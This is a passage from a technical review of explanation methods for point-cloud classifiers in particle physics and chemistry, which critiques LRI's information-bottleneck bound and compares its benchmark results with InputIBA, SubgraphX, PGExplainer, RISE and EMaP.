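2. Find a mask λ_G for the pixels, with noise of its own, such that the masked image produces about the same distribution of features in the deep layer. Two networks compete in this step: one generates masked images, while the other tries to tell their features from the target ones.
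3. Use this masked image to define a new reference, and run the bottleneck again on the pixels. The resulting mask Λ is the attribution.

The new reference solves one problem, but the bound no longer holds. For a pixel with value x and average value μ, the reference has mean λ_GΛx + (1 − λ_GΛ)μ, so it depends on the image. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, a pixel with λ_G = 1 has a penalty of zero for every value of Λ, even though its noisy value can reveal the original almost exactly. With λ_G = 0, the formula reduces to the one in IBA. The penalty therefore measures what a pixel transmits beyond what the earlier mask allows.

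Zhang and colleagues intend their explanations to apply only in a small neighbourhood of one image. If the image is almost known beforehand, there is little left to learn about it, and a reference near that image is reasonable. But the number of bits then measures something different from the number in IBA, where the reference covers all images. Zhang and colleagues also note that their formula still assumes that pixels are independent, and that a better approximation would drop this assumption.

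InputIBA produced better maps than IBA. On 1,000 images, a score for how tightly a map fits the box around an object was 0.476 for InputIBA, 0.356 for IBA and 0.283 for Grad-CAM. For a recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, IBA marked every word of an example review, while InputIBA picked out relevant ones. Grad-CAM did slightly better than InputIBA when the highest-ranked pixels were removed from small images and the classifier was retrained, but InputIBA matched it after Zhang and colleagues smoothed their maps. One InputIBA map takes 24 seconds on a single graphics processor, which would be slow for a large set of collision events.

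### InfoCons and the problem of mixed features

*InfoCons* applies the bottleneck to point clouds and runs into a problem that is mostly hidden in images. Its simplest version learns a mask value for each point at a middle layer, with a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 as the reference for the mask. This works for PointNet, which computes each point's features separately until it pools them. In PointNet++ and similar networks, each point's features also contain information about its neighbours, and nearly all points received high scores.

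The full version mixes noise into the features, as IBA does, using a Gaussian reference with the mean and variance of the point features. The noise is meant to remove what is specific to the point while leaving a rough description of its neighbourhood. The definition computes both the mean and the variance from the features of the cloud being explained. If the reference therefore differs from cloud to cloud, the classifier would still have access to the cloud's average features when every point scores zero.

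*InfoCons* also gives an example of how hard it is to construct a point cloud without information. When all 1,024 points in a cloud lie at the same position, PointNet classifies the cloud as a guitar with 99.2 per cent certainty. Moving points to the centre, as some explanation methods do, is therefore not a neutral way to remove them.

LRI avoids mixed features by adding noise to the points themselves, so it is clear which point each score belongs to. But at the input, a reference that suited all clouds would be a shapeless blob, and LRI uses one much closer to the original cloud.

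### The gap in LRI's derivation

For LRI-Gaussian, Miao and colleagues begin with a valid reference, which they get by drawing a cloud at random from the data and adding noise from N(0, σI) to its points. This reference is a mixture with one component around each possible cloud, and it is the same for every input. They then replace the density of the mixture with the density of the noise alone. The divergence becomes the sum over points of KL(N(0, Σ_v) ‖ N(0, σI)), which is the penalty in LRI's loss. But this is the divergence from a reference centred on the input cloud, and step 4 rules out such a reference.

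A simple counterexample has two equally likely clouds of one point each, at positions 0 and 10 on a line. If the noise and the reference both have variance 1, the penalty, which is supposed to be an upper bound on the mutual information, is 0. The true mutual information is almost exactly 1 bit, because the midpoint is five standard deviations from each point and the noisy position therefore identifies the cloud almost every time. A shared Gaussian reference with mean 5 and variance 26 would give a valid but loose bound of 2.35 bits.

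LRI-Bernoulli has the same gap. When α and every keep-probability are 0.7, the penalty is zero, but about 76 of an event's 109 hits remain at their exact positions.

The penalty is an upper bound on the information that the noise itself contains about the cloud. Someone who saw only the displacements of the hits, without their final positions, could learn a little about the event by seeing which hits moved less. A classifier, however, receives the displaced hits, and the penalty does not bound the information they contain about the cloud.

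If the number of possible clouds is finite, a constant repairs the bound. The mixture contains the component around cloud C with weight P(C), the probability of that cloud, so its density is at least P(C) times the density of that component. Replacing the component with the whole mixture therefore raises the divergence by at most ln(1/P(C)). Averaged over clouds, this gives

I(noisy cloud; cloud) ≤ average penalty + H(C),

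where H(C) is the entropy of the data and the penalty excludes the factor β. No smaller constant works for every dataset, since the mutual information equals H(C) when the clouds lie far apart and the noise is at the reference level. But mutual information can never exceed H(C) anyway. The repaired bound is therefore no tighter than one that ignores the noise completely. If each of the 3,241 events in ActsTrack is equally likely, H(C) is 11.7 bits, and the bound is at least 11.7 bits whatever the generator does.

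In reality the positions of hits vary continuously, so H(C) is infinite. A different constant covers this case for the coordinates. Let every point have the shared reference N(0, σI), centred on the origin instead of on the point. For a point at position r,

KL(N(r, Σ) ‖ N(0, σI)) = KL(N(0, Σ) ‖ N(0, σI)) + |r|²/(2σ).

The last term doesn't depend on the noise, so training LRI-Gaussian minimises a valid upper bound, apart from a constant that training can't change. But that constant is large. At the 10 per cent setting of Miao and colleagues' rescaling, coordinates that follow a bell curve have a standard deviation of about 8, so with σ = 1 the constant is about 46 bits per coordinate. For an event with 327 coordinates, the bound would be roughly 15,000 bits or more.

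### What remains of minimal sufficient information

A representation is sufficient if it contains all the information the input has about the label, and minimal if it contains nothing else. The evidence for sufficiency is fairly good. LRI's classifiers predict about as well as ordinary ones, so the noise has not destroyed much of the information that ordinary training would have used.

The claim of minimality is much weaker, because the reference noise removes so little information. Miao and colleagues had to enlarge the noise ellipses twentyfold in length to make them visible in their pictures of collision events. A person could reconstruct the background tracks from the noisy hits. On SynMol, the noise barely moves irrelevant atoms and doesn't change their element. The penalty doesn't push the generator to add more noise than this, since it rises again when the variance exceeds σ.

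Learned noise can still be interpreted as measuring information about a hit's exact position. If positions vary continuously and the noise is small compared with the distances over which the data vary, halving the noise's standard deviation in one direction adds 1 bit of this information. A hit whose determinant is 64 times smaller than another's therefore has its position specified with 3 more bits. The determinant measures how precisely the classifier receives each position, which is noise tolerance on a logarithmic scale, but not how many bits the hit supplies about the label. For example, a hit might need ten more bits of precision than its neighbours even when the label is a yes-or-no answer, which contains at most 1 bit.

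A larger σ would bring LRI closer to its stated aim. If the reference noise were as wide as the whole detector, a hit noised at the reference level would reveal almost nothing about its original position, and the second constant would shrink to about 0.7 bits per coordinate. But the classifier would have to train on clouds where most hits are in random places. The small-noise formula would fail, and the eigen-directions would describe displacements much larger than the width of a track.

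### Whether the noise makes models more robust

The predicted benefit is robustness to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trains on and the data it later receives. A model that ignores background hits should be unaffected if their number grows. But compression alone doesn't guarantee robustness, even with a valid bound. Suppose a quirk of the simulator reveals the label in a single hit, while the muon tracks reveal it through twenty. The bottleneck would favor the quirk because it requires less information, and the model would fail on real data. PointMask's partial recovery from planted letters shows that random masking can also work against a shortcut, so the question needs experiments.

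Miao and colleagues trained classifiers on collision events with 10 particle tracks and tested them on events with more. In *GeSS*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran a related test as part of a larger benchmark for scientific point clouds. They trained classifiers at a pileup level of 10, meaning that 10 background collisions accompany the one of interest, and tested them at levels of 50 and 90. Miao and Li, two of LRI's creators, also co-wrote *GeSS*. In the table, the number after ± is the standard deviation between training runs.

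| Test | Measure | Ordinary training | LRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tracks to 50 tracks | AUC | 85.96 ± 1.74 | Bernoulli 89.95 ± 1.31, Gaussian 89.89 ± 1.15 |
| Pileup 10 to 50, EGNN | Accuracy | 87.65 ± 0.30 | 88.15 ± 0.31 |
| Pileup 10 to 90, EGNN | Accuracy | 80.99 ± 1.40 | 81.43 ± 0.80 |
| Pileup 10 to 50, DGCNN | Accuracy | 86.56 ± 0.96 | 85.25 ± 0.04 |
| Pileup 10 to 90, DGCNN | Accuracy | 79.84 ± 1.08 | 78.65 ± 0.39 |

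In Miao and colleagues' test, both versions of LRI gain about 4 points. With five runs per method, the gain is about four times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They report that LRI also did better at the other numbers of tracks they tried. The results on PLBind offer further support, because its test proteins are more recent than its training proteins. With Point Transformer, the AUC on PLBind rose from 83.13 to 86.83 for LRI-Bernoulli and 86.71 for LRI-Gaussian, but with EGNN the gains were below 1 point.

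The benchmark shows no such advantage. LRI is slightly ahead with EGNN and slightly behind with DGCNN, but none of the four differences is clearly larger than the variation between the three runs of each. MixUp, which trains a classifier on blends of pairs of examples, did better than LRI with EGNN, at 89.41 and 82.29 per cent.

These results matter because pileup, as Zou and colleagues describe it, is the kind of change against which the bottleneck should help most. They divide each event into a causal part, which determines the label, and an independent part, which has no further connection with it. More pileup changes only the independent part. But with LRI and EGNN, accuracy still fell from about 96 per cent at the training level to 88 and then 81 per cent, almost as steeply as with ordinary training. Some loss is unavoidable, since background tracks can cross the muon tracks or resemble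 them, but a model that had discarded most information about the background should have lost noticeably less accuracy than an ordinary one.

LRI also helped where the theory gives no reason to expect it. In another of the benchmark's shifts, the signal changes from the decays in the training data to a decay into three muons, and LRI raised EGNN's accuracy from 65.98 to 67.49 per cent. On a different change of signal, accuracy was lower with LRI (69.91 per cent) than without it (70.72 per cent). The gains and losses don't follow the division into causal and independent parts.

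Several differences in design could explain why the two studies disagree on added background:

- AUC depends only on how a classifier ranks events, while accuracy also depends on the threshold between "yes" and "no". If extra hits push the scores of all events upwards, accuracy falls even when the ranking stays intact. LRI could improve the ranking without preventing this drift.
- Pileup counts collisions, each of which can produce many particles, so going from 10 to 50 isn't the same change as going from 10 to 50 tracks.
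- Both studies chose settings with the help of shifted data, but to different degrees. Miao and colleagues validated on events with 30 tracks before testing on 50, whereas Zou and colleagues validated on events from the test distribution itself. The benchmark's choice of settings was therefore better matched to the test for every method, which may have reduced LRI's advantage.

Reporting both AUC and accuracy for the same events would show how much the choice of measure matters. Neither comparison isolates the effect of learning where to put the noise, because ordinary training uses no noise. A fairer control would delete every hit with the same probability, or shift every hit by the same reference noise, and train the classifier without a generator. If this control did as well as LRI on crowded events, training on varied data would explain the benefit without the information bottleneck.

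## Whether the top-ranked points are the right ones

A ranking can correctly identify either of two patterns in the input. The decisive pattern is the part that determines the label in the task, such as the muon hits in a collision that produced a Z boson. The sensitive pattern is the part that a particular trained classifier responds to. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) observe in *Towards Understanding Sensitive and Decisive Patterns in Explainable AI* that studies rarely distinguish the two, and often test for one while drawing conclusions about the other. A physicist who wants to learn something new from the data needs the decisive pattern, while someone deciding whether to trust a classifier needs the sensitive pattern, especially where it differs from the decisive one.

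### A correct explanation that fails the benchmark

Suppose a fault in the simulator gives one background hit the same position in every event with a Z boson, and a classifier checks only for that hit. A correct explanation ranks this hit first and the other 108 hits tied for last. If 23 of the hits come from muons, this ranking's AUC for identifying them is 49, about the same as guessing. A picture that highlighted the muon tracks regardless of what the classifier did would score 100, but it would not show the physicist the fault.

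Networks that classify everyday objects show a milder version of this. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks*, score each point by summing the absolute values of its features just before pooling, the step where the network merges all points into one description. They tested three networks on objects surrounded by stray points, which were absent from the training data. The stray points got higher scores than the points on the object, and the larger their share of the total score, the less accurate the network was. The scores therefore probably reflected which points influenced the networks, even though the stray points were irrelevant to the object's class.

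For a classifier f and a cloud C, Zhu and colleagues define the sensitive pattern as the subset S, within a size limit, that maximises

|f(C) − f(C without S)| − |f(C) − f(S)|.

Removing S should change the output a lot, and keeping only S should change it little. No such formula exists for the decisive pattern, because people have to label it using what they know about the task.

### Four datasets with labelled points

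Miao and colleagues prepared four datasets in which the important points have labels. Training doesn't use these labels, only the evaluation does.

| Dataset | Question | Inputs | Points per input | Important points per input | Which points count as important |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActsTrack | Did a Z boson decay into two muons? | 3,241 | 109.1 | 22.8 | Hits of the two muons |
| Tau3Mu | Did a tau particle decay into three muons? | 129,687 | 16.9 | 5.5 | Hits of the three muons |
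| SynMol | Does the molecule contain two given chemical groups? | 8,663 | 21.9 | 6.6 | Atoms of both groups |
| PLBind | Does a small molecule bind strongly to the protein? | 10,891 | 339.8 | 132.2 | Amino acids at or near the binding site |

The labels are most secure for SynMol, because the two groups, a carbonyl (a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen) and an unbranched chain of carbon atoms, define the answer. For ActsTrack, Miao and colleagues checked that every event with a decay has a pair of muons whose combined mass is close to that of the Z boson, 91.19 GeV. Tau3Mu also has to come from simulation, because its tau decay is so rare under the accepted theory of particle physics that any detection would be evidence of new physics.

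The PLBind labels are the least certain. They mark 39 per cent of an average protein as important, because they include amino acids with a known contact to the bound molecule and all others within 15 ångströms of it. The distance comes from earlier work, which found that this region of a protein was enough for a network to design molecules that bind there. But some amino acids in the region may not affect the strength of the bond.

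In all four datasets, only inputs with the answer "yes" have labelled points. The scores therefore don't cover explanations of a "no".

Miao and colleagues compared LRI with GradGeo, GradGAM, BernMask, BernMask-P and PointMask on these datasets. They ran every method five times on each of three architectures: DGCNN, Point Transformer and EGNN. GradGeo uses the gradient of the prediction with respect to a point's coordinates, while GradGAM, an adaptation of Grad-CAM, uses gradients with respect to the features that the network computes for the point. BernMask and BernMask-P both learn a mask over the points for an already trained classifier. BernMask optimises the mask separately for each input, as GNNExplainer does for graphs, and BernMask-P trains a network to produce it, as in PGExplainer.

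They report the AUC and the precision among the top m points, which is the percentage of those points that are important. For ActsTrack, m is 12 or 24, because each of the two muons leaves about 12 hits and a classifier might need only one of them.

The AUC penalises a ranking that finds only part of the labelled pattern. Suppose an event has 24 muon hits, and a ranking places k of them first and all other hits in random order. Its AUC is 50 + 50k/24. If those k hits are one complete track of 12, the AUC is 75, although the precision among the top 12 hits is 100 per cent. The precision among the top 24 is about 56 per cent.

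### How well LRI's rankings match the labels

These are the results with DGCNN.

| Method | ActsTrack, AUC | Tau3Mu, AUC | SynMol, AUC | PLBind, AUC | PLBind, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| GradGeo | 65.92 ± 1.55 | 80.76 ± 0.31 | 72.10 ± 9.66 | 52.83 ± 4.63 | 55.68 ± 2.47 |
| GradGAM | 82.96 ± 2.42 | 68.42 ± 4.04 | 81.98 ± 5.54 | 53.76 ± 3.38 | 55.50 ± 4.83 |
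| BernMask | 68.85 ± 4.72 | 54.28 ± 1.15 | 49.69 ± 9.22 | 48.18 ± 4.14 | 48.36 ± 3.32 |
| BernMask-P | 88.16 ± 3.22 | 54.99 ± 14.06 | 70.51 ± 39.52 | 48.88 ± 5.66 | 42.70 ± 8.37 |
| PointMask | 49.85 ± 6.11 | 52.92 ± 2.56 | 74.22 ± 3.31 | 51.38 ± 3.12 | 45.36 ± 1.91 |
| LRI-Bernoulli | 90.29 ± 1.39 | 77.88 ± 1.03 | 96.03 ± 1.54 | 55.47 ± 2.06 | 67.56 ± 5.38 |
| LRI-Gaussian | 95.49 ± 0.34 | 81.38 ± 0.62 | 99.02 ± 0.36 | 51.81 ± 3.24 | 63.88 ± 3.18 |

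On ActsTrack and SynMol, LRI-Gaussian leads on every architecture and every measure. With DGCNN, its precision among the top 24 hits on ActsTrack is 79.87 per cent. A ranking that finds only one track would score 56 per cent, so LRI-Gaussian usually finds most of both tracks. On SynMol, its precision among the top 8 atoms is 77.04 per cent, close to the maximum of about 83 per cent, since the average molecule has only 6.6 important atoms.

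LRI-Bernoulli's advantage is less certain. Its two-point lead over BernMask-P on ActsTrack is small compared with the variation between runs, and with EGNN its AUC of 78.57 is slightly below GradGAM's 79.44.

The results for Tau3Mu are close for a different reason. GradGeo needs no training beyond the classifier's, yet it comes within a point of LRI-Gaussian with DGCNN and ties with it on Point Transformer, where GradGAM is slightly ahead of both. This fits the small-noise calculation, in which learned noise ranks points by the length of the gradient. On ActsTrack, the gap between GradGeo and LRI-Gaussian is almost 30 points. Either the noise there contains much more than the gradient, or LRI's training has produced a classifier that depends more on the muons. The table isn't enough to tell which, because GradGeo ranks the hits for an ordinary classifier and LRI ranks them for the classifier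 it trains.

The learned masks are unstable. BernMask-P's AUC has a mean of 70.51 and a standard deviation of 39.52, so some runs must have ranked the right atoms near the bottom. BernMask does this consistently on SynMol with Point Transformer, where its AUC is 25.28 ± 3.52. Reversing that ranking would give an AUC of about 75, but a user without labels wouldn't know to reverse it.

On PLBind every method has an AUC close to chance, but LRI-Bernoulli's precision among the top 20 reaches 67.56 per cent with DGCNN and about 73 per cent with the other two architectures. Miao and colleagues take this to mean that only part of the binding site decides how strongly the molecule binds. The arithmetic supports this interpretation, since a ranking that placed 20 amino acids from the binding site first and the other 320 amino acids in random order would have perfect precision among the top 20 but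 an AUC of only 58. Such a low AUC is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the top of the ranking, the part a chemist would read.

### Whether presence or position matters

Miao and colleagues also use the two versions of LRI to compare the tasks. They conclude that both the presence and the position of points matter in ActsTrack and SynMol, because both versions do well on them. LRI-Bernoulli does better on PLBind, which might indicate that the presence of certain groups of amino acids matters more than their exact location.

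Atom positions should matter in SynMol because the dataset leaves out hydrogen atoms and has no list of bonds, so a carbonyl and an alcohol both appear as an oxygen atom next to a carbon atom. The main clue is the distance between the two atoms, which is about 1.2 ångströms for a carbonyl's double bond and 1.4 for an alcohol's single bond. Reference noise on both atoms blurs this distance by roughly 0.1 ångström, enough to make the two groups harder to tell apart. The generator should therefore learn to put less noise on these atoms.

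The evidence on PLBind is weaker. In Miao and colleagues' results, LRI-Bernoulli has clearly higher precision among the top 20 points than LRI-Gaussian with Point Transformer (72.98 to 62.76 per cent), but its lead on the other two architectures is within the variation between runs. Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten runs each. LRI-Bernoulli again led with Point Transformer (68.86 to 57.70 per cent), but LRI-Gaussian was slightly ahead with EGNN (74.40 to 72.14) and DGCNN (63.16 to 61.75). If the difference came from the task, it should appear with all three architectures.

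The two versions can also score differently for reasons unrelated to the task. For example, a small penalty weight makes LRI-Bernoulli's ranking vulnerable to small errors in the generator. Both versions are also scored against the same labels, which mark a point as important without showing whether its presence or its position matters. A dataset in which position can't matter, such as one where the task is only to predict whether a molecule contains chlorine, would test the interpretation directly.

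### Testing rankings against both patterns

Zhu and colleagues tested rankings against both kinds of pattern, using the same four datasets and three architectures. They compared eight post hoc methods with five self-interpretable ones, including both versions of LRI, and trained ten models for each setting. They measured how well rankings matched the decisive pattern by the AUC against the labelled points or, on PLBind, the precision among the top 20.

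For the sensitive pattern, they removed the top-ranked fraction of points and recorded how much accuracy fell, then kept only that fraction and recorded the fall again. The fidelity is the first fall minus the second, plus one, all divided by two. For example, if accuracy falls by 35 percentage points when the top fifth is removed and by 10 when only the top fifth is kept, the fidelity is (0.35 − 0.10 + 1)/2, or about 63 per cent. They averaged the fidelity over fractions from 20 to 90 per cent. A random ranking scores about 50 per cent.

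The table shows selected results with EGNN. GNNLRP passes the prediction score backwards through the network along chains of neighbouring points. SubgraphX searches for the subset of points that affects the prediction most.

| Method | SynMol, fidelity | SynMol, AUC | ActsTrack, fidelity | ActsTrack, AUC | PLBind, fidelity | PLBind, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 57.62 | 57.82 | 93.55 | 69.38 | 79.27 | 57.89 |
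| Integrated Gradients | 72.98 | 78.59 | 79.22 | 68.78 | 85.97 | 60.68 |
| GNNLRP | 76.28 | 81.75 | 93.41 | 86.01 | 82.47 | 67.17 |
| SubgraphX | 88.06 | 86.70 | 92.00 | 62.93 | not run | not run |
| LRI-Bernoulli | 80.97 | 92.04 | 87.63 | 80.97 | 50.94 | 72.14 |
| LRI-Gaussian | 82.97 | 97.13 | 90.93 | 92.93 | 54.97 | 74.40 |

Among the post hoc methods, SubgraphX generally had the highest fidelity, followed by GNNLRP. A single SubgraphX run on Tau3Mu took more than 72 hours, so Zhu and colleagues left the method out on the two larger datasets. GNNLRP did no better than guessing with Point Transformer. For the decisive pattern, LRI-Gaussian scored best with every architecture on SynMol and ActsTrack, and with two of three on Tau3Mu.

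Self-interpretable methods don't always rank points well. CIGA, which looks for patterns whose relation to the label stays the same across environments, scored 43.98 on ActsTrack with EGNN, worse than guessing. GNNLRP also did better than LRI-Bernoulli in that setting.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that fidelity can't show whether post hoc or self-interpretable methods are better at finding sensitive patterns. All the post hoc methods explain the same ordinary classifiers, while each self-interpretable method trains its own. LRI-Bernoulli's classifier was also trained on clouds with missing points, which may help it in a test that removes points.

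SubgraphX on ActsTrack comes close to the case of a correct explanation with a poor benchmark score, with a fidelity of 92.00 and an AUC of 62.93. A ranking that placed six of 24 muon hits first and the rest in random order would have almost the same AUC, so the low AUC doesn't mean that the classifier ignores the muons. A classifier that needs only a few hits from each track would produce both numbers.

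The results for PLBind are the reverse. With EGNN, LRI finds more of the binding site than the post hoc methods do, but the fidelity of both versions of LRI lies between 50 and 57 on all three architectures. Removing the amino acids LRI ranks highest therefore affects its classifier hardly more than removing random ones. The test deletes points, which may put LRI-Gaussian at a disadvantage because it only moves them, but LRI-Bernoulli is built around deletion and does no better. PLBind is a clear exception to Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that LRI's classifiers are generally sensitive to the patterns LRI picks out. One possible reason is that the classifier also receives the small molecule and may have learned to rely on it more when the protein was noisy.

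### Whether accurate classifiers use the decisive pattern

A good post hoc explanation would find the decisive pattern if the classifier used it, but even an accurate classifier may not use it. Zhu and colleagues checked whether classifiers rely on the pattern by treating the labelled points as the explanation and measuring their fidelity for 50 ordinary classifiers of each architecture. The published figures appear to use a scale on which a random ranking scores about 0 instead of 50. With EGNN on ActsTrack, the labelled points scored 85.46, close to the best post hoc method's 90.12. With DGCNN on SynMol, they scored 1.75, compared with 24.27 for the best post hoc method, although these classifiers are right about 99 per cent of the time.

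Zhu and colleagues interpret such gaps as a basic mismatch between what the task requires and what the classifiers respond to. Part of the gap may come from the test. A classifier that has only received whole molecules may classify a loose fragment of seven atoms as negative, even if it relies on those atoms in a whole molecule. This seems quite likely for DGCNN on SynMol, because almost every post hoc method there has a fidelity close to that of a random ranking. A fairer test would replace the other atoms with plausible ones instead of deleting them.

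Zhu and colleagues trained 150 classifiers of varying quality for each dataset and architecture. On SynMol and ActsTrack, explanations of the more accurate classifiers matched the decisive pattern better, for both post hoc and self-interpretable methods. The researchers advise against looking for decisive patterns in tasks that no model can predict well. Checking the classifier's accuracy is a useful first step for a physicist because it requires no labelled hits.

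### Combining explanations of several classifiers

If ten classifiers differ only in their random starting weights, whatever they have in common is more likely to come from the task. Zhu and colleagues therefore applied each post hoc method to ten classifiers and averaged the scores of each point. Explanations with higher fidelity got more weight, and those no better than random were supposed to get none. (Their printed formula takes a minimum where it must mean a maximum.)

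The average improved most rankings. The relative gain over a single classifier was 12.97 per cent on SynMol, 9.42 on ActsTrack, 7.02 on Tau3Mu and 8.43 on PLBind. On ActsTrack, Grad-CAM gained about 5 to 9 points. Integrated Gradients and a method that multiplies the gradient by the coordinates gained less than one point, so the errors of these two methods there are mostly the same in all ten classifiers. PGExplainer gained the most:

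| Architecture and dataset | PGExplainer, one classifier | PGExplainer, ten classifiers | LRI-Gaussian, one classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGCNN, SynMol | 49.56 ± 39.82 | 94.69 | 98.23 ± 1.00 |
| DGCNN, ActsTrack | 92.63 ± 1.57 | 95.01 | 94.18 ± 0.88 |
| Point Transformer, ActsTrack | 88.39 ± 3.13 | 91.71 | 91.85 ± 1.15 |
| EGNN, ActsTrack | 33.54 ± 23.17 | 63.59 | 92.93 ± 1.58 |

An improvement from 50 to 95 can't come only from averaging out small differences, so some of the ten rankings must have been nearly reversed. The weights probably removed them. To test whether several classifiers were necessary, Zhu and colleagues also averaged several runs of PGExplainer on one fixed classifier. With DGCNN on SynMol this gave only 42.49, so the variety of classifiers matters a lot in that case. On ActsTrack the same control gave 92.91, only two points below the full combination.

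Ten ordinary classifiers and a suitable post hoc method can thus match LRI-Gaussian on some tasks. But the user has to choose the method without labels, and the last row of the table shows how badly a poor choice can perform. Zhu and colleagues didn't combine several LRI models, which would be the natural comparison. The combined ranking also doesn't explain any one classifier, so it doesn't help someone who has to approve a particular one for use.

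### Other explanations of LRI's own classifiers

LRI's high scores could mean that its classifiers depend more on the decisive pattern, or that its noise reveals this dependence better than other methods do. Zhu and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by applying six post hoc methods to classifiers trained with LRI. The table shows AUCs averaged over the three architectures.

| Explanation | SynMol, ordinary classifier | SynMol, LRI-Gaussian classifier | ActsTrack, ordinary classifier | ActsTrack, LRI-Gaussian classifier |
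|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 75.15 | 83.41 | 66.23 | 74.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 75.71 | 86.14 | 66.28 | 74.50 |
| GNNLRP | 72.25 | 74.08 | 74.20 | 76.41 |
| PGExplainer | 71.63 | 42.12 | 71.52 | 85.59 |
| LRI's own noise | – | 96.14 | – | 92.99 |

Zhu and colleagues write that every post hoc method consistently matches the decisive pattern better on classifiers trained with LRI. Their averages show this in 20 of 24 comparisons, but PGExplainer's average falls from 71.63 to 42.12 in one of the other four. The two gradient methods improve by 8 to 10 points with LRI-Gaussian on both datasets, which is good evidence that the training changes what the classifier responds to. The learned part of the noise may not be responsible, though, since training with the same reference noise on every point might have a similar effect.

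LRI's learned noise still scores 7 to 10 points higher than the best post hoc explanation of the same classifiers, so a change in the classifier explains only part of LRI's advantage. The noise may pick up responses over a wider region, which gradients miss. The gradient method may also be at a disadvantage because it multiplies the gradient by the coordinates, whereas the small-noise calculation ranks points by the length of the gradient alone. Less favourably, the generator may identify the muons itself and pass this information on through the noise. Its ranking would then describe the generator as much as the classifier.

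The 2024 study shows that LRI's scores are repeatable. On ActsTrack with DGCNN, LRI-Gaussian had an AUC of 94.18, compared with 95.49 in the original. But the study isn't an independent replication, because two of LRI's creators, Miao and Li, co-wrote it and it uses the datasets they prepared for LRI.

### Tests without labelled points

Later work on point clouds has often relied on removal tests, which need no labels. Levi and Gilboa tested their feature scores on 2,468 everyday objects. They removed between 10 and 90 per cent of the points, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where a smaller area means a better ranking. For PointNet, the area was 39.20 with the feature scores, 50.68 with the best version of LIME, 61.95 with gradients and 68.65 with random removal. LIME did better than the feature scores for DGCNN, with an area of 34.80 compared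 with 41.05, but it took 50 seconds per object, while the feature scores took 0.003 milliseconds once the network had run.

Levi and Gilboa also proved why gradients do badly on PointNet. Its last step keeps only the largest value of each feature, so with N points and F features, at least N − F points have a gradient of zero whenever N is larger than F. This limit doesn't apply to Miao and colleagues' experiments, where the classifiers add up the features of all points. Levi and Gilboa didn't test LRI, and their measure concerns only the sensitive pattern.

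Qu, Gao and colleagues (2025), who had no part in LRI, tested one version of it in *RISE*, which explains networks that predict properties of molecules from the positions of their atoms. These networks connect all atoms within a cut-off distance, which gives far more edges than chemical bonds. RISE learns a radius for each atom and keeps only the edges to atoms within it, with a fixed budget for the sum of the radii. The test measures how well the network predicts from the remaining edges.

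With the SchNet network and the tightest budget, the average error for a molecule's dipole moment was 0.596 for RISE, 1.884 for PGExplainer, 2.972 for GNNExplainer and 6.087 for LRI-Bernoulli, each with 44 to 50 per cent of the edges. With SEGNN, another network, LRI-Bernoulli was often a close second, and for polarizability its error was slightly lower than that of RISE (26.247 against 26.261), both with less than a third of the edges. However, the error on the complete graph is 0.110, so neither explanation kept anything close to what the network needs.

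These results are compatible with LRI's scores on SynMol because the two tests measure different things. LRI ranks atoms, and Qu and colleagues describe it as scoring an edge by the product of its two atoms' scores. It may therefore keep a long edge between two important atoms. But these networks depend most on short edges. When Qu and colleagues removed the shortest fifth of the edges, SchNet's error for polarizability rose from 0.118 to 0.739, compared with 0.248 when they removed the longest fifth. A method that favors short edges therefore has an advantage even if it has learned nothing about the particular molecule, so keeping only the shortest edges would be an informative baseline.

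The test also applies LRI to continuous properties, although Miao and colleagues developed it for classification. Qu and colleagues left out LRI-Gaussian, the version with the best rankings on SynMol, because it perturbs positions and so can't be compared directly with methods that select edges.

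## Whether a jointly trained noise generator explains the classifier

LRI trains its noise generator and its classifier together. Cloak and the generator version of Information Bottleneck Attribution instead freeze a trained classifier and train only the generator. Freezing preserves the classifier the physicist wants to understand, but the noisy inputs may be unlike anything in its training data. Joint training adapts the classifier to the noise, but it also produces a different classifier, which may learn to predict the label from the noise itself.

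### Noisy inputs that a frozen classifier has never met

Hits in ActsTrack lie on the detector's layers, the only places where a particle leaves a record. Gaussian noise moves them off the layers, to places where no real event has a hit. As with the unnatural pixel values in Cloak, a hit may then rank as important only because the frozen classifier responds badly to impossible positions.

In *EMaP*, Vu, Mai and Thai (2025) examined this problem for LIME and similar methods. They assume that real inputs lie near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible inputs, and they recommend adding noise only at right angles to that surface. They argue that noise along the surface can change the shape of the whole dataset, even though it would keep each input realistic. Suppose the data form a letter C, and a model's output rises from 0 at one end to 1 at the other.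 Noise along the C can close the gap between the ends, so that the output jumps between 0 and 1 over a short distance.

Noise at right angles also changes the distances between data points less. If two points are 10 units apart and each moves 1 unit along the line between them, their distance can become 8 or 12. If they move at right angles to that line, the distance becomes at most 10.2. Vu and colleagues prove a worst-case version of this for small noise on a flat surface.

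EMaP, their method, has four steps.

1. Learn a map of the training data in two or three dimensions.
2. Take the input and a few training examples from each class, and fit a flat surface to the data around each of them.
3. Draw Gaussian noise and subtract the part that lies in the flat surface.
4. Pass the noisy copies to LIME, and weight them by their distance from the input on the low-dimensional map.

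Vu and colleagues tested how unusual the perturbed inputs are by training discriminators, networks that learn to tell perturbed inputs from real ones. On images of digits and clothing, the discriminators easily detected the perturbations of LIME and of SHAP, which replaces features with average values from background data. They detected EMaP's perturbations much less often. EMaP also improved LIME's explanations of product reviews, in a test where the words the classifier used were known.

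So common perturbations produce inputs that a network can recognise as artificial. But a discriminator is trained specifically to find such differences, and an ordinary classifier may ignore them. The better explanations can't be attributed to the noise alone, because EMaP also changes how LIME measures distance. Vu and colleagues tested only LIME with fixed noise. They say the main limitation is that the method needs a good low-dimensional map, which is hard to compute for complex data.

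EMaP's rule would also exclude some of the most informative displacements in LRI. If a muon hit moves slightly along its track, the event still looks real, so this displacement lies roughly along the data surface and EMaP would leave it out, even though a physicist would want to compare it with a displacement across the track. Gat and colleagues do nearly the opposite of EMaP and draw noise mostly in directions in which the data vary.

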